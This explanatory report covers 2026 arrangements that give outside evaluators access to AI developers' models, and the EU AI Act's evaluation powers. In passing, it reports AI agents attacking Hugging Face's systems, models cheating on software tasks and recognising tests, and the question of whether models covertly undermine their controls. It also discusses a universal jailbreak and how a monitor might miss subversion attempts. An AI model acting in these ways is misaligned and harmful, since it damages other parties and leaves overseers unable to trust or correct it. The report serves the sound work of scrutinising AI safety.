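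METR had a similar arrangement with several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

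### Safeguards that changed after the test

An evaluator's findings may also be out of date by the time a model is released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes AISI's tests of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI rated the most capable model on individual cyber tasks. In six hours, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round the safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI couldn't run the tests properly to verify this.

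AISI could therefore conclude that an earlier set of safeguards had failed, but it could not tell whether the released set worked. If OpenAI's "verified" jailbreaks were ones that testers had already found, blocking them is an easier test than withstanding another six hours of attacks by experts. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, says the public has only OpenAI's word to rely on, though he accepts that the new safeguards may be sound.

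The case is difficult to place on the January scale because the levels describe how deeply an evaluator can examine a model, while AISI lacked a proper test of the final configuration. Even white-box access to an earlier version wouldn't have made up for that.

### Inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reviewed the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Both researchers were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

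This was closer to AL3 than to AL1 in the amount of information it provided. The dates span 16 working days, somewhat short of the 20-day figure, although that figure is meant for evaluations of models.

The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. They couldn't disclose these redactions independently, as they could in some earlier evaluations. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability they found that affected its production safeguards. They said they hadn't verified the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's statement that they were made. Both groups expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

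Mother Jones describes another investigation that summer, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI's offices for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Time limited their work as much as secrecy did. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

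### The assessments announced in November

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. On 16 November 2026, it announced four longer arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with assessors working inside the company. The assessors are from Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire.

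| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and test runs, monitoring records |
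| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find faults and improve alignment | The models' internals |

Only Goodfire's assessment clearly involves white-box access. METR can sample from checkpoints and Transluce can read chains of thought, both of which count as black-box access in the January scheme. Apollo's access to the models may be similar. These three mostly gain information about training and internal tests, which no customer can get. Such information may be more useful than access to activations for some purposes. In the 2025 auditing game, for example, the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data.

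Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will have six weeks from early December and has agreed with OpenAI on a fuller assessment in early 2027, though the two haven't settled the details. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI says that reports from independent assessors can show people more clearly how AI companies evaluate and manage risks, and that assessors may find failures the company hadn't anticipated. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed with five other companies in September.

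### What the assessors may publish

Outside assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

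These rules are a clear improvement on the summer pilot. If Apollo reports that it found no sign of a behaviour, its terms also let it tell readers if OpenAI withheld the records most likely to show that behaviour. Without that right, readers might not be able to tell whether a finding was based on full records or a fraction of them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives similar terms, but adds that Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish any results about such models, so the public report will leave out the models that outsiders have no other way of examining. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them.

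Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

Goodfire's position is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. It will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence than an assessment meant mainly to inform them.

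In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit. But a company can fix a weakness without an outsider confirming that the fix works, as happened after the summer pilot.

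### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Many AI safety researchers think the November arrangements fall far short of this. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors has access to the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx says employees help assessors find their blind spots. For example,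 an assessor can't ask to see a log without knowing it exists, which is a good reason to let assessors talk to people the company didn't choose.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Two other safety employees who also lost their jobs have voiced similar concerns. They know the company well but have also been in a dispute with it.

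Mother Jones points out that OpenAI described the scope of METR's assessment as "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that independent researchers would ideally have the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine also objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

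OpenAI told the broadcaster that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Companies have some reason to be cautious. Charnock and colleagues mention the risk that evaluators who work with several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. On-site devices and staff checks reduce this risk, so it is unclear why an assessor who has passed the checks can't read internal messages on an OpenAI laptop.

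Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments as voluntary work with credible partners but insists that they don't meet Altman's commitment. This seems fair. The assessors could learn a lot in four months and will be able to tell readers about many of the things they couldn't see.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's chief executive had made a similar promise on the same day as Altman. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators can look at that material and report their conclusions.

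CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments without prior approval, subject only to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

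According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, METR can publicly describe the nature of any redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. If this works as described, METR won't depend on a list of approved contacts.

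Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, and most will get less information than METR, so far the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

As written, METR's terms at Anthropic are much better than any of its terms at OpenAI. Under the January scheme, METR should be able to get information close to AL3. Its access to the models may also come close to that level, if Anthropic's risk assessment teams can work with activations and gradients. But Anthropic wrote the terms and could change them. A better test of the arrangement will be whether METR publishes something that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

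### What European law provides

All of these arrangements depend on a company's agreement. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, however, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents aren't enough to judge whether it complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can fine a company that refuses access.

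The article doesn't mention weights or activations. "Other appropriate technical means" could presumably include them, but a company might argue that an API is enough. The power belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so it doesn't give a university or a nonprofit the right to examine a model on its own initiative.

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it, and time. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Where it suits the risk and the method, signatories must also provide the system prompt, the training data and past test results. For monitoring after release, they must give outside evaluators access to the versions of the model with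 the fewest safety measures, and to those versions' chains of thought.

The code doesn't specify how much access to the model is "appropriate". It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. On their reading, a signatory could meet the minimum without giving outsiders access to log-probabilities.

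### From access to evidence

Access lets evaluators run tests, but they still need a test whose result would be different if the company's claim were false. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, meaning attempts to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo can examine OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. If it finds no attempts in the flagged records, the monitoring may still have missed some.

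How much an empty list of caught attempts shows depends on how likely the monitor was to catch one. If the models made five attempts and the monitor had a 60% chance of catching each one independently, the chance that it missed all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If it had only a 10% chance each time, it would miss all five 59% of the time. The empty list would be strong evidence in the first case and almost none in the second. To estimate the monitor's catch rate, Apollo would have to plant attempts and count how many it catches. The planted attempts would have to resemble real ones, which is hard if nobody has seen a real one. Apollo's plan includes the related question of whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

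Such evidence is harder to interpret when models recognise tests (see "Experiments that compare output-only testing with inside access"). Records of ordinary internal use are valuable partly because nobody staged them for an evaluation, so embedded assessors have an advantage over anyone who can only send prompts.

Readers also need to know enough about the evidence to judge it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives all three estimates and explains why they differ, so readers can see that the measurement is weak. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, its access would have been the same, but readers would have had far less reason to question the figure.

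Most academic researchers can't take part in these arrangements, which companies and governments have made with a few specialised organisations. University groups mostly have open-weight models and the public interface, with its terms of use. A university group could still give GPT-5.6 Sol software tasks of its own and would probably see some of the same cheating in the commands the model issued. But the group couldn't read the raw reasoning behind those commands or repeat the tasks on the version without safeguards.
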